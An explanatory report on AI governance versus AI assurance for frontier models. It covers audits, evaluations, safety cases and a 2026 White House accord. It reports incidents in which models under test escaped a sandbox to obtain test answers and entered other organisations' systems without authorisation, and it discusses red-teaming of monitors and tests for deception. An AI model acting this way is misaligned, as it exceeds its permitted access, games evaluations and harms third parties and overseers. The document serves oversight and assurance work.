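# AI Governance and AI Assurance: The Difference, and Whether Assurance Must Mature Before Frontier AI Is Trusted

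## Frontier AI and who checks it today

AI governance is the set of rules, decision rights and duties that determine what the makers and users of AI may do, who decides, and who answers for the outcome. AI assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence so that someone other than the maker has grounds for confidence in a claim about an AI system or company. The claim might be that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or that a company can protect its models from theft. Governance and assurance both apply to all AI, but they matter most for frontier AI, a small group of very capable general-purpose systems. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, outsiders examine these systems less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

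### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A model is the trained part of an AI product that takes in text or images and produces a response. A system is the model plus the software around it, such as a chat window, a search tool or a way to run commands on a computer. People call a system an agent when its software lets the model work through a long, multi-step task by itself.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system whose performance on a broad set of tests is within a year of the best. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI without changing, as newer ones overtake it. They define the frontier by capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability is more closely linked to the harm a model could do. They sort that harm into four kinds: deliberate misuse, such as in cyberattacks; unintended behaviour;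 theft of the model or of users' data; and social effects such as addiction to AI.

A frontier developer, in their usage, is a company that trains such a model from scratch or substantially extends what an existing one can do. A bank that builds a customer assistant on a model it has bought is only a user. The distinction matters for checking because a fault in a frontier model can reappear in every product other firms build on it, and auditing the bank's assistant would be of little use if nobody had audited the underlying model.

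In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, names Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (home of xAI) and Google DeepMind as the top American laboratories. Meta also builds frontier models. These companies mostly keep their best models on their own computers and sell access. Other developers, most of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without permission, but its developer has little control over how people use it.

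### What developers publish

Most of what the public learns about the safety of a frontier model comes from two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, in which a company sets out levels of danger and promises what it will do if a model reaches them. For each type of harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the company usually sets a capability threshold and commits to certain safeguards once a model crosses it.

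Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). OpenAI has a cybersecurity threshold that it labels "critical". After some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, AI safety experts took this as a sign that the models had reached that threshold, Platformer reported in *A big week for AI denialism*. Those experts had no say in the decision, because the company that writes the thresholds also decides when a model has crossed one, unless a law or contract provides otherwise.

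The developer publishes the system card later, when a model is ready for release. It describes how it tested the model, what the model could do, how the model behaved and what risks remain. Developers often include results from outside testers, some of whom had access to information that the public never sees. Readers still have limited means of judging the card. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and rarely lets a reader tell whether the company softened or left out bad results. They accept that some secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of how a model might help with a chemical or biological attack would help an attacker.

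System cards accompany releases, so they also fail to cover models that a company never releases. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months, or keep it internal for good.

### Who does the checking

Checkers who work for a frontier AI developer can see almost everything, usually much more than outsiders can, but they also have a greater stake in the result.

The developer's own staff do the most extensive testing. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, probes the company's models for dangerous abilities. Such teams can work on a model before anyone outside knows it exists, and they have the complete records of its behaviour. But they work for a firm that wants to ship a product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product can launch on time.

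The best-known non-profit evaluator outside the AI companies is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It evaluates frontier models to help companies and the public understand the models' capabilities and risks, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Apollo Research, another specialist evaluator, is known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them.

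Governments have set up their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models to find risks before they reach the public. Developers give it access that few outsiders have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that its staff can measure the underlying model's full ability. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Testing by the two institutes before release has found safety problems that developers then fixed, which is some of the clearest evidence so far that outside checks can change a product.

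Commercial firms make up the rest. Some sell testing, such as Irregular, which runs cybersecurity evaluations for Anthropic and Meta. Audit and certification firms examine a product or a company against a written standard and report whether it conforms. One such firm from outside AI, UL Solutions, has long tested and certified electrical goods and other products. It has taken an interest in AI, and one of its employees co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

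So are employees of METR and Apollo Research. Organisations like these would gain work if developers had to submit to audits, which is a reason for caution about the paper's case for auditing. Its description of present practice is less open to that doubt, and Nguyen also calls the independent evaluation field "nascent" and short of dependable access. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer does give assessors more access, it does so through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors may publish. The supply of qualified assessors is a separate difficulty.

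### Where the word "assurance" comes from

The term "assurance" came to AI from financial auditing and safety engineering. In financial auditing, a company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accountant examines the records and gives a written opinion, so that investors need not take the managers' word. Assurance here means the confidence that the accountant's opinion adds to someone else's statement, and a full audit provides more of it than a brief review. Brundage and colleagues follow this usage when they define an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, that provides assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. In safety engineering, assurance is the work of showing that a system such as an aircraft, a railway signal or a reactor is safe enough to operate. The project's own engineers do much of this work, starting at the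 design stage. They list the ways the system could fail and gather evidence that each failure is unlikely or harmless enough to accept. Accountants mostly judge a past year's records against settled rules, whereas engineers have to argue about how a machine will behave in future. AI assurance draws on both fields because it calls for an outsider's opinion on a company's statements, many of which are predictions about a machine.

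### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Frontier models had been improving quickly for years. One of METR's measures is the length of task an AI agent can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months over the six years to early 2025, a more than thousandfold increase. Agents that can work for longer can also do more damage when they go wrong, and precautions that were adequate for one generation of models may not be adequate for the next. AISI admitted that in its own testing it had judged the risk of giving agents open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and had not revisited that judgement fast enough as the models improved.

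On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had broken out of an isolated test environment and tried to get the answers to the test OpenAI was giving them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). In a later summary, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI called it the most severe activity of this kind that it had identified from its models, and traced it mainly to a research model used only internally. The company first treated the incident as a security problem but came to see it as misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their task in ways their developer did not want.

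OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Xinhua reported in *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) that two of the three had not noticed the access until Anthropic told them. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data.

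On 5 August, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Around the same time, AISI disclosed an incident of its own, which its security staff had discovered on 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

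These cases are not equally alarming. OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to be closed. Anthropic's and Meta's models had internet access because of configuration errors in tests that involved Irregular, and Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. AISI had left the connection open on purpose. Anthropic and AISI also ran their tests without safeguards that the public versions have. The incidents therefore can't be used to determine how often a released model would act this way in ordinary use, and AISI warns against trying.

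The incidents are more informative about the checking. Irregular and AISI ran tests to find dangers, and some dangers arose during those tests. Anthropic's search of its own records was also incomplete. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. Its staff found that set in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR, which had not yet properly begun. The set contained a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic reported this on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by which time it had widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

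METR had by then completed a first investigation at OpenAI. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). AISI, a government tester, also said it intended to have METR review its incident.

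The companies responded by promising outside checks. By mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give independent evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish without editorial control, apart from limited redactions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an independent external auditor or evaluator, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Signing the accord does not give an auditor the criteria to audit against, the working methods or the standing to report bad news that the job requires.

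How does governing frontier AI differ from giving assurance about it, and how far does each depend on the other? Must the institutions that give assurance mature before people can have stable trust in frontier AI, or can that trust reasonably come first?

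## What governance does and what assurance does

Accountants have the most exact definition of assurance, partly because clients pay for it and investors sue when it proves worthless. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards most countries use or adapt, defines it in ISAE 3000, its standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. Firms apply this standard to company reports on carbon emissions, for instance, and could apply it to a developer's statements about the safety of its AI.

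### Assurance among accountants, engineers and policymakers

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner, usually an accountant, collects enough suitable evidence to give a conclusion that raises the confidence of "the intended users other than the responsible party". The responsible party answers for the thing being examined, and the intended users rely on the conclusion. Besides these three parties, the work needs a subject matter, criteria to measure it against, evidence and a written conclusion.

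Suppose an AI company states that a criminal gang could not steal its models. The company is the responsible party, and its security arrangements are the subject matter. The criteria might be a published security standard that describes the kinds of attacker a company must keep out. The practitioner could gather evidence by reading access logs, interviewing engineers and hiring people to attempt a break-in. The written conclusion goes to the users, who might be investors, a government, or a bank that runs part of its business on the models.

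ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that two competent practitioners using them would reach much the same result. "The model is safe" fails this test, because one practitioner might take it to mean that the model refuses dangerous requests and another that it never acts against its instructions. A practitioner who can't find suitable criteria should normally decline the work. The responsible party also can't be the only user of the report. If an accountant examines a company's controls and reports only to the managers responsible for them, the work is advice rather than assurance.

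Engineers use the word a little differently. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international standard for systems and software, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim here is a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions, with a stated allowance for uncertainty. An engineer would ask the company in the example which models it meant, how well funded a gang it had in mind, and how many months the claim covered. The words "will be" allow for claims about how a machine is going to behave. Under this definition, the people who built the system can provide the grounds, as long as they are good ones, whereas an accountant's conclusion has to come from somebody else.

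The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for businesses, describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means collecting data on how a system performs. Evaluating means judging its risks, for example against benchmarks in a standard. Communicating means telling other people the result, perhaps eventually through a certificate. The methods the guide lists range from mathematical proof to assessments of a product's likely effect on human rights. Either in-house teams or outside firms can do the work, some of which an accountant would call risk management.

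The accountants' definition requires that someone other than the maker be able to rely on the result. That requirement is the part most worth keeping for frontier AI, because the public already has the makers' own claims. The engineers' definition better suits the statements people want to rely on, because most of them are about what a model will do once many people are using it.

### Governance in companies and in public policy

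Corporate governance is usually defined as "the system by which companies are directed and controlled", a phrase from the Cadbury Report, which a British committee wrote in 1992 after a run of financial scandals. The report makes directors responsible for governing a company and shareholders responsible for appointing the directors and the auditors. In an AI company, this system determines whether the head of safety can stop a launch or only advise against it, and which director hears about the disagreement.

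Public policy needs a wider definition of governance, because many rules come from outside the company. The UK government defines AI governance as the laws, regulations, policies, institutions and norms that people can use to determine how decisions about AI are made. That definition covers an act of parliament, a hospital's purchasing rule and a developer's own safety framework.

Both definitions are about decisions, such as a rule that no model may help a novice make a biological weapon. The rule may be wise, but it isn't evidence about whether any model follows it.

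### A working test

The definitions suggest classifying an activity as governance if it decides what must be true and who is accountable for it, and as assurance if it provides grounds for believing that it is true. This distinction works better for activities than for organisations, since one organisation often does both.

The cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026 illustrate the difference between governance and assurance. A developer governs when it decides that its test machines must have no route to the internet and makes an executive responsible for that. An engineer provides assurance by trying to reach the internet from one of those machines and reporting the result to someone who relies on it. Anthropic expected its test machines to have no internet access but had not checked this well enough.

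Assurance depends on governance for its criteria. Without standards, according to the UK government's guide, "we have advice, not assurance". The guide's example is a bias audit, which examines whether a system treats groups of people unfairly. Before starting, the auditor needs an agreed definition of bias, an account of the processes a responsible organisation should have, a way to measure bias, and a limit on how much is acceptable. A statistician can find that a hiring tool rejects qualified women slightly more often than equally qualified men, but somebody with authority has to decide whether the difference is tolerable.

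Much testing of frontier models is done without agreed limits for judging the results. A tester may find that a model completes six of the ten steps in a simulated cyberattack, but whoever sets the rules has to decide whether six is too many. If nobody has set any rules, the tester can only publish the number. Governance also settles practical matters for testers, such as who may see the company's records, who pays, and whether the testing comes before or after release.

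Governance needs assurance because, without evidence, nobody can tell whether a company is keeping a rule. If Anthropic had promised at the start of 2026 that its models would never enter another organisation's systems without permission, its managers could have said in good faith that June that the company had kept the promise. They would have been wrong, because the January intrusion had already broken it, though the company did not find the intrusion until August. Evidence can also show that a rule is out of date, as AISI found with its policy on internet access.

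Someone must also have a duty to act on the evidence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff concerns are not formal audit findings, but a company can ignore an audit finding too if no specific person has to respond to it.

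### The comparison with aviation

Aviation is a useful model of how governance and assurance fit together. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any failure that could bring down an airliner be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at roughly one in a billion per hour of flight. Setting that limit is governance. Assurance is the work of showing and checking that a design meets the limit. The manufacturer makes its case using fault analyses, laboratory tests and test flights, and the FAA or people it has authorised examine it. If the case is good enough, the FAA formally approves the design by issuing a type certificate. This is governance again because it gives permission.

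Frontier AI has no target failure rate like aviation's one in a billion, and no settled list of failures that a regulator could apply one to. It also lacks the fixed design that a type certificate covers. An aircraft maker must get approval for a major change, whereas a frontier model can gain abilities when a customer connects it to a new tool. Frontier models can also be dangerous before release, so release isn't the natural time for a check. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, whereas an unfinished airliner in a hangar endangers few people.

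No practical amount of testing could demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure for software, so aviation engineers don't try to prove it. They classify each piece of software by how bad its failure would be, and require stricter development methods for the worse classes. Those methods include tracing the code back to written requirements. Developers train a frontier model on data rather than writing it line by line, so its parts have no such requirements to trace back to. AI developers can adopt aviation's division of labour between the people who set the target and the people who show that a design meets it, but they will need other ways to get much of the evidence.

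### Whether assurance is a part of governance

The UK government calls assurance "a key aspect of broader AI governance and regulation". The Cadbury committee similarly described the annual audit as a cornerstone of corporate governance. On this view, a system for directing an organisation is incomplete without a way to find out what the organisation is doing.

Assurance professionals often describe assurance as separate from governance, because governance is one of the things they examine. An examiner who took part in a company's governance would be examining their own work. Desai (2026), the head of a cybersecurity assessment firm, credits assurance professionals in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* with experience in "evaluating governance, internal controls and supporting evidence". The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, likewise describes internal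 audit as an independent activity that evaluates an organisation's governance, among other things.

Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to define "governance". If the word covers every mechanism that shapes decisions about AI, it includes assurance, because assurance provides evidence that shapes those decisions. If it means only directing and controlling, assurance is separate, because the people who report on how well that is done must be independent of those doing it.

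In practice, whether assurance is treated as part of governance mainly affects who controls the assurers. A company that regards assurance as part of its governance may put the people who check its safeguards under the executive who built them. It may also offer its governance as evidence that its safeguards work, though a company can have a safety committee, a published framework and a chief risk officer and still have a model that does what the framework forbids. If assurance is treated as wholly separate, rule-makers may leave the market to develop checks while the checkers wait for someone to give them criteria.

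It seems best to treat the duty to obtain assurance as part of governance, and to leave the judgement to someone other than the people it concerns. Company law takes roughly this approach to accounts. It requires an audit, has shareholders appoint the auditor, at least formally, and bars managers from writing the opinion.

### Four hard cases

A law that requires testing can look like both governance and assurance. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This requirement is governance. The tests produce evidence, and they become assurance when somebody judges the results against criteria for the benefit of people outside the company.

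California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) works less directly. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on how they have assessed catastrophic risks, and the law forbids materially false statements about those risks. The act doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor, but it gives any future auditor a set of public claims to check, for which the company is legally accountable. The act's effect will depend largely on how the state applies it, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to matter for AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

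A company's internal audit team is harder to classify because its role depends partly on who relies on its work. ISAE 3000 allows the user and the responsible party to belong to the same organisation, as when a supervisory board wants assurance about what the executives have told it. By the same reasoning, internal auditors who report to an AI company's board, rather than to the managers they examine, can give that board assurance. They can give the public little assurance, because from the public's position the company is reporting on itself, though an outside auditor may use their work as evidence. If the team starts to design safeguards or approve launches, it is governing, and someone else will have to check those decisions.

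The UK's AISI can test models but has no legal power to block their release. Its work falls on the assurance side, but not all of it is assurance in the accountants' sense. When the institute set out its approach to testing in 2024, it said it did not aim to declare any system safe. By the UK government's standard, then, AISI often gives advice rather than assurance, though developers have acted on that advice.

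A tester without formal power can still end up governing. If developers came to treat a good result from AISI as the standard for an acceptable model, AISI's choice of tests would in effect set the rules, even though no minister had decided on them.

Bodies that license products do both jobs openly. The US Food and Drug Administration examines a drug company's trial results, which is assurance, and decides whether the company may sell the drug, which is governance. The same evidence can lead to different decisions. If the agency accepts that a drug damages the liver in one patient in a thousand, it might approve the drug for a fatal cancer but refuse it for headaches.

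The large advantage of putting both in one body is that an applicant who won't hand over the data gets no licence. AISI has no comparable power over developers. But a regulator that has approved a product has a reason to play down later evidence against it. In American aviation, Congress partly addressed this by giving crash investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA and can recommend new rules but not make them.

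### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence combines governance and assurance in a two-page document. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, explains that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

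The accord as a whole is a weak act of governance. It sets out what frontier developers should do but creates no legal duty. Mascellino reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Duball noted that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. The text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will become law later. For now, a company that breaks them answers to its own board and the public.

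The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, at first without dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published deadlines, which remain voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Function | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
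| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Governance, which also produces evidence | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal check | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Assurance for the company's leaders | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
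| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Assurance | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and see that the company fixes problems | Governance | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The internal controls are the hardest to classify. A decision that models must not enter other people's systems is governance because it sets a requirement. The monitoring that goes with it records what the models did, but the staff who run the models keep those records for their own use. An accountant would treat the controls as the subject matter that the internal team and the outside auditor examine.

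The wording of the December deadlines blurs this distinction. In September the companies promised an internal team to check that the controls and monitoring worked. By December, the commitment in Stan's list was to form a team "to monitor model safety". A team that monitors the models is operating a control, and if it also reports on whether the monitoring is good enough, it is assessing its own work. The change may just be loose drafting, but a company could meet the December commitment without having anyone check the monitors.

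The board committee governs, because it receives other people's findings and must make sure the company acts on them. It depends on the internal team and the auditor for nearly everything it knows. If they wrongly report that the controls work, the committee will approve things it should stop, however independent its members are.

The external auditor's job is the clearest case of assurance in the accord. In ISAE 3000's terms, the company is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner, and the controls are the subject matter, but the criteria do not exist yet. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place, a month after they are due to have hired the auditors who might use those standards as criteria. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, so they will write at least some of the criteria for their own audits.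 An auditor can do useful work before the criteria are final, by learning how a company works and what records it keeps, but can't reach a conclusion in the accountants' sense without them.

It is also unclear who the intended users are. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the aim was to "give the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). But the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and neither Mascellino nor IANS mentions any duty to publish them. A board can get assurance from a confidential report, but the public would learn only that an audit had taken place, not what the auditor concluded, what the audit left out or whether the company disputed the result. Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection, and Duball reported that he told reporters it was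 very hard for someone to come in and get into models this complex.

Desai makes the best-known complaint about the external layer, which is that the accord never defines who counts as an independent assessor. It has no rules on qualifications, on what independence requires or on how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might give its auditor wide access and the freedom to report bad news. The other might agree a narrow scope with a firm that had helped to design the controls, and get a favourable report that customers mistook for approval of the whole system. The timetable makes this more likely, because an auditor who starts work before the standards exist is an obvious choice to help write them.

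Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. She proposes remedies that include minimum qualifications and, in some cases, accreditation. These would favour firms that already have both over newer research groups such as METR. Her commercial interest is a reason for more caution about the remedies than about the complaint. The December commitment is only to hire an external auditor, and a large accounting firm, a specialist in testing models or a consultancy with close ties to the developer would each appear to satisfy it.

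## Tests, audits, certificates and safety cases

The White House accord lets a company hire either an auditor or an evaluator, but they do different jobs, and their reports support different conclusions. Much of the policy debate conflates these jobs. For example, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from the American digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, uses "third-party AI assessment" for audits, certificates, government testing and assessors who work inside a company.

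Brundage and colleagues use "evaluate" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company, and "verify" to mean confirming whether a claim is true. An audit can include both.

### What each activity can support

Suppose a company wants the public to believe that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. It could start with an evaluation, in which testers give the model relevant questions and tasks and score its answers. The result shows only that this version of the model, with these tools and this much effort from the testers, achieved this score. The testers are responsible for the score, and the company or a regulator usually decides whether it is too high. A reader can infer roughly what the model could do under those conditions, but it is statistically difficult to determine how far the result extends to others.

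*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing assessors inside AI companies. It says most third-party evaluations have tested models through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers. Evaluators who work this way can learn a good deal about the model but little about how the company uses it internally.

The company could also hire red-teamers, who attack a system in whatever ways they think might work and report which attacks succeeded. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the company learns only that these people did not find one in the time they had. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.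 The exercise did not show how many others remained.

A developer can promise external red-teaming without promising independent evaluation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety frameworks, gave one developer 25% for outside replication of its tests. The developer had committed to external red-teaming, but not to letting outsiders run or audit its benchmarks or its studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Under that framework, it could truthfully say that outside experts had red-teamed its model while it alone ran the tests that determine whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.

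A compliance check compares what a company has done with a rule. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with that part of the act. A reader could infer from a clean report that the developer had published a framework with the required contents, but not that the framework's limits were strict enough to keep a novice from getting dangerous help. Readers also learn little from a check against a narrow rule. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology considers its scope too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

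In certification, a certifying body judges compliance with a published standard and issues a certificate to those who pass. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier developers already have credentials of this kind for their security. These include certificates under ISO's international standards and SOC 2, which is strictly an accountant's report on how a company protects the data it holds. A customer can infer from these credentials that an outsider found the company's security arrangements adequate at the time of the examination, but not whether the company's model can help with biological weapons.

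An auditor of the company in the example might rerun some of its tests, read the records of the decision to release the model, and interview the people who made that decision. The auditor would then give a conclusion on the company's claim and take responsibility for that conclusion. A reader can infer that the claim is accurate, with confidence that depends on how much the auditor saw.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" more narrowly, for examinations of what a system produces, usually after its release and with a punitive purpose. They use "assurance" for work that also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They tried their assurance process on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, neither of them frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues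 would call much of this assurance work an audit. Because usage varies, the stated scope of an assessment is a better guide to its value than its name.

### Fixed standards and open questions

Some of these activities check a system against a fixed standard, and others are open-ended investigations of how it works and what harm it might do. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), a blog post by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, calls the first "compliance assurance" and the second "risk assurance".

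Certification, business audits, formal verification and accreditation are compliance assurance. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a requirement. In accreditation, a body confirms that testers and certifiers are competent. Red-teaming and impact assessments are risk assurance. CDEI also classes bias audits as risk assurance, despite their name, because the auditor feeds test cases into a system and studies the outputs. A bias audit becomes a compliance check once somebody sets a limit on acceptable bias, as the UK government's later guide recommends.

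Compliance assurance produces results that are comparable across companies, but it can miss dangers that the standard's writers did not think of. A checklist from 2025 would probably not have included a check for whether a model might break into another company to find the answers to a test. Open-ended work, such as red teaming, has a better chance of uncovering such behavior, but its results are harder to compare because two competent teams may look in different places and disagree about how serious a finding is. The two approaches can complement each other, since rule-writers can turn a red team's discovery into a check that every company must pass.

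CDEI considers independent third parties essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance, where they may simply contribute expertise. This is reasonable when a company studies its own product to improve it, but less convincing for frontier AI, where there are few agreed standards and much of what the public needs to know is still an open question. Assessors must decide which dangers to look for and when to stop looking, and a company planning to launch a model has an interest in both decisions.

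CDEI proposes that companies do open-ended work internally and that outsiders then test that work using compliance methods. But those methods need clear standards, and CDEI named the lack of clear standards as the main barrier.

### Measuring directly or checking the company's statement

An assessor can measure a subject against criteria and report the result, or check a measurement that someone else, typically the company, has made. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), the British version of the accountants' assurance standard, calls the first a direct engagement and the second an attestation engagement. In an attestation engagement, the assessor concludes whether the measurement is free from material misstatement, meaning any error or omission big enough to matter to the people relying on it.

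METR has done work resembling each kind, though not under the accountants' rules. In its attestation-like work, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model.

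METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected to the argument itself, because a model might speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could automate the research completely.

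On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluation results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A pass-or-fail review could not have recorded both of METR's judgments, that Anthropic's claim was right and that Anthropic had not shown it to be right.

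METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to a direct engagement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, in which METR assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents that the companies used internally. METR wrote the assessment itself, so it did not have to start from any company's statement about its own safety. METR stated that the companies had required no redactions of information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

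A direct assessor can choose the questions and put the same ones to several companies. But the assessor needs more access, and someone else would have to check the assessor's measurements. With an attestation, the company commits itself in writing, so others can hold it to what it wrote. But the assessor may spend most of the time on questions the company chose to answer.

### A safety case, step by step

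A safety case brings the results of tests, audits and other work together into an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a reasoned explanation, backed by evidence, of why a system is safe enough to use under particular conditions. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people in industries such as energy and transport to doubt that following design rules was enough, and safety cases then spread. The developer writes the case. A reviewer, preferably independent, looks for faults in it and should assume that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. A board or regulator then decides whether to accept the case.

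The developer first sets an objective, which defines "safe enough". In the argument, the developer then divides the objective into smaller claims that would together show it has been met. Evidence supports each claim, and the scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds.

The table applies this method to the claim about biological weapons. The risk limit comes from an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who don't suggest that such a sketch would be adequate for a real model. The right-hand column shows what happens to the case if testers find the model has the dangerous capability.

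| Part of the case | The model lacks the capability | The model has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million | Unchanged |
| Argument, step 1 | A novice could not make a weapon without help at certain difficult stages | Unchanged |
| Argument, step 2 | The model cannot give useful help at any of those stages | False; the developer must argue instead that safeguards stop novices from getting the help |
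| Argument, step 3 | The model therefore keeps within the risk limit | Follows only if the safeguards almost never fail |
| Evidence | Experts' analysis of the stages; tests with the safeguards off; a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't | Attacks on the safeguards; error rates of the filters; records of monitoring; checks on protection against theft |
| Scope | This version, through an API, with an allowance for users getting more out of it over the next year | Also requires that the safeguards stay in place and that attackers don't find better methods |

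The case fails at step 2. The original version was what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, because it relied on the model being too weak to cause the harm. The developer doesn't have to predict what users will want or how the model will behave, because even a determined user can't get help that the model is unable to give. Uncertainties remain, such as whether the experts identified the right stages and whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, but there are established ways to investigate both.

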